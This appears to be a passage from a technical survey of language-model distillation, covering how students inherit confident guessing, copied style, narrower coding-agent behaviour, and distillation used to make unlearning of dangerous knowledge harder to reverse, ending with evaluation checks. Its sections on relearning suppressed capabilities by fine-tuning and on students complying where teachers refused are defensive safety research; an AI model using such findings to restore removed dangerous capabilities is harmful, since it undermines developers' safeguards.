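A student can also lose its teacher's honesty about what it doesn't know, even if it imitates the teacher as well as possible. Suppose the teacher knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and says "I don't know" to the other 10. The student knows only 40 of those 90 answers. Of the 60 questions the student can't answer, the teacher answers 50. The student can't tell which 50, so its best imitation is to guess an answer to these questions 83% of the time.

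Suppose a guess is right 10% of the time. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the student that imitates its teacher does worse in an important respect than one trained to answer only what it knows:

| Student | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the teacher | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Answers only what it knows | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The student learned to answer as confidently as the teacher without learning the facts that justified the teacher's confidence. This problem gets worse with a better teacher. If the teacher could answer 99 of the questions correctly, the student would learn to guess 98% of the time. Accuracy scores would not reveal the problem, because the student that guesses would score highest.

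Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, suggest that developers may want to avoid fine-tuning a model on knowledge it lacks, since this trains it to guess. They credit this argument to earlier writers. Their experiments measured tone and accuracy separately, not how confident students were about particular facts they lacked, so the results are consistent with the argument but don't test it directly.

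A more recent paper, *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), examined questions that students had answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterwards. Invented facts were most common in questions that tested knowledge. The paper attributes part of this to the teachers, which had become overconfident during reinforcement learning. Those students were therefore also copying a flaw, which the teacher in the example above did not have.

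*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that standard distillation made each student's answers less varied, but separately trained students still differed considerably from one another. If several students each answer a factual question consistently but disagree with one another, most of them must be wrong. A single student's consistency is therefore weak evidence that its answer is correct.

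*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) argues that soft labels should reduce invented facts because they convey the teacher's uncertainty to the student. They can help with the 10 questions the teacher couldn't answer, but not with the 50 that only the teacher could answer. However, *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that, for the facts a teacher was least confident about, soft labels gave the correct token only about half the weight that ordinary training did. Students trained on soft labels recalled those facts less well.

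### Style without ability, and what reasoning distillation changed

Gudibande and colleagues tested whether open models could match ChatGPT by imitating it. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users shared. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The students had learned ChatGPT's style very well. Before training, a LLaMA model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%. Two separate answers from ChatGPT agreed on this only slightly more often, at 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. Factual accuracy moved the other way. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31:

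| Training data | 7-billion-parameter student | 13-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

The researchers acknowledge that the drop after broad training may partly reflect a conflict between conversational answers and the short ones the test requires. The last row shows that imitation could improve a narrow skill when the data covered it. The students also picked up some useful parts of ChatGPT's style, as they learned to decline certain requests and wrote less toxic text.

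In 2023, training students to imitate broad conversations did not improve their problem solving either. Distillation has since produced large gains in mathematics, such as the jump on competition problems reported by the Qwen3 team. A written-out solution shows the student each step, so the student can learn a procedure and apply it using knowledge it already has. But a procedure can't supply a fact the student lacks, so distillation has helped reasoning more than factual recall.

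Students can copy a teacher's reasoning habits, such as checking an answer, without learning to use them well. *Distillation Traps and Guards* describes students that reached a correct intermediate answer, began an unnecessary check and then changed to a wrong answer. The teachers, given the same unfinished text, kept the correct answer 89% to 95% of the time.

### A coding agent with fewer habits than its teacher

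A student may also change how it works in ways that its final answer doesn't show. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared how coding agents fixed software bugs by looking at actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. One of the agents, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model fine-tuned on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The comparison covered 284 runs by Claude, the teacher, and 498 by the student.

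The student used every type of action the teacher used. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their action patterns was 0.25 (0 means identical distributions), while the divergence between models of the same family from different generations averaged 0.52. Student and teacher were also both unusually likely to create a file and then immediately run a test.

But the student's actions were less varied, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower than the teacher's. This is equivalent to choosing among about a quarter fewer equally likely options ($2^{-0.41} \approx 0.75$). The narrower range could make the student more efficient on familiar bugs, or leave it with fewer alternatives when its usual approach fails.

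Successful runs shared slightly more of the teacher's patterns of tool use than failed runs did (0.204 versus 0.193), and Oderinwale suggests that closer imitation could therefore improve the student's success rate. The difference is too small to be strong evidence for this, especially without a significance test. Failed runs may also involve harder bugs, which call for different actions. The study covers only one teacher and one student. It has no results for the Qwen student before distillation, so it can't separate inherited habits from those the student already had.

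### Losing a capability on purpose

A student that starts from random weights can learn only what its teacher's outputs show. This is a problem when the transfer set never prompts the teacher to refuse, because the student then has no refusals to learn from. It is useful when a developer doesn't want the student to inherit something from the teacher.

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. Most methods only suppress the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that two students can match a teacher's outputs closely but differ greatly in how quickly they learn something the teacher was never taught. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the teacher, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model, as the first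 student, to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly in both languages. When they fine-tuned this student on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the teacher learned it. A second student, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher.

A developer rarely has a model that never saw the dangerous material, so the researchers instead used one that had gone through unlearning. In one method, they trained the bilingual model to make nearly uniform predictions on Korean text. Its loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to more than 11, while its loss on English barely changed. They then distilled this model into a fresh student of the same size.

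To test the removal, they fine-tuned each model on the forgotten material for 500 steps at ten different learning rates and recorded the most successful attempt. The distilled students relearned much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, including when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division. The students could have picked up the forgotten material during distillation, because soft labels can reveal more than a teacher's visible answers, as the experiments on memorised data showed.

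Training a fresh student is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights were

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ controls the amount of damage. As in Stanton and colleagues' experiments with blended weights, starting near the teacher makes copying easier. But it also preserves more of the hidden capability, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the removal more robust but the repair more costly.

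At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computing power and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering would have required labels for all of it.

These results come from models of 100 and 300 million parameters. The researchers also used a milder setting to try to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B. The removal became harder to reverse, but the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its original pretraining. The method is also limited by the quality of the teacher. When one unlearning technique had also damaged the teacher's addition and subtraction,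 distillation gave less impressive protection. Even perfect removal would not stop someone from teaching the model the same material from scratch.

### Checks before a student replaces its teacher

Comparing the student with the undistilled model is worthwhile for every behaviour the developer cares about, using the formatting the student will receive in deployment. Running the teacher and student on identical prompts also lets the developer count cases where the teacher refused and the student complied. Overall refusal rates can hide these cases, because two models with the same rate can fail on entirely different requests.

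Detecting rare failures takes many prompts. If a student complies with none of 100 harmful requests, its true compliance rate on similar requests could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 requests, that upper limit falls to 0.3%. Developers should sample several responses to each prompt, since one sentence in a response can change the outcome, and include harmless requests so that a student can't score well by refusing everything.

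Factual tests should penalise wrong answers more than "I don't know". With one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining, the guessing student in the earlier example scores 0 and the cautious one scores 40. The test should include questions that the teacher can answer and the undistilled student can't, because training on questions of this kind teaches the student to guess.

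For agents, developers can compare the sequence of actions as well as the success rate, particularly on tasks where the student's first approach fails. If the student is supposed to lack a dangerous capability, its ordinary answers are not enough to confirm this. Developers can fine-tune a copy on a small amount of the removed material and compare how quickly the capability returns with how quickly a model that never had it learns it.
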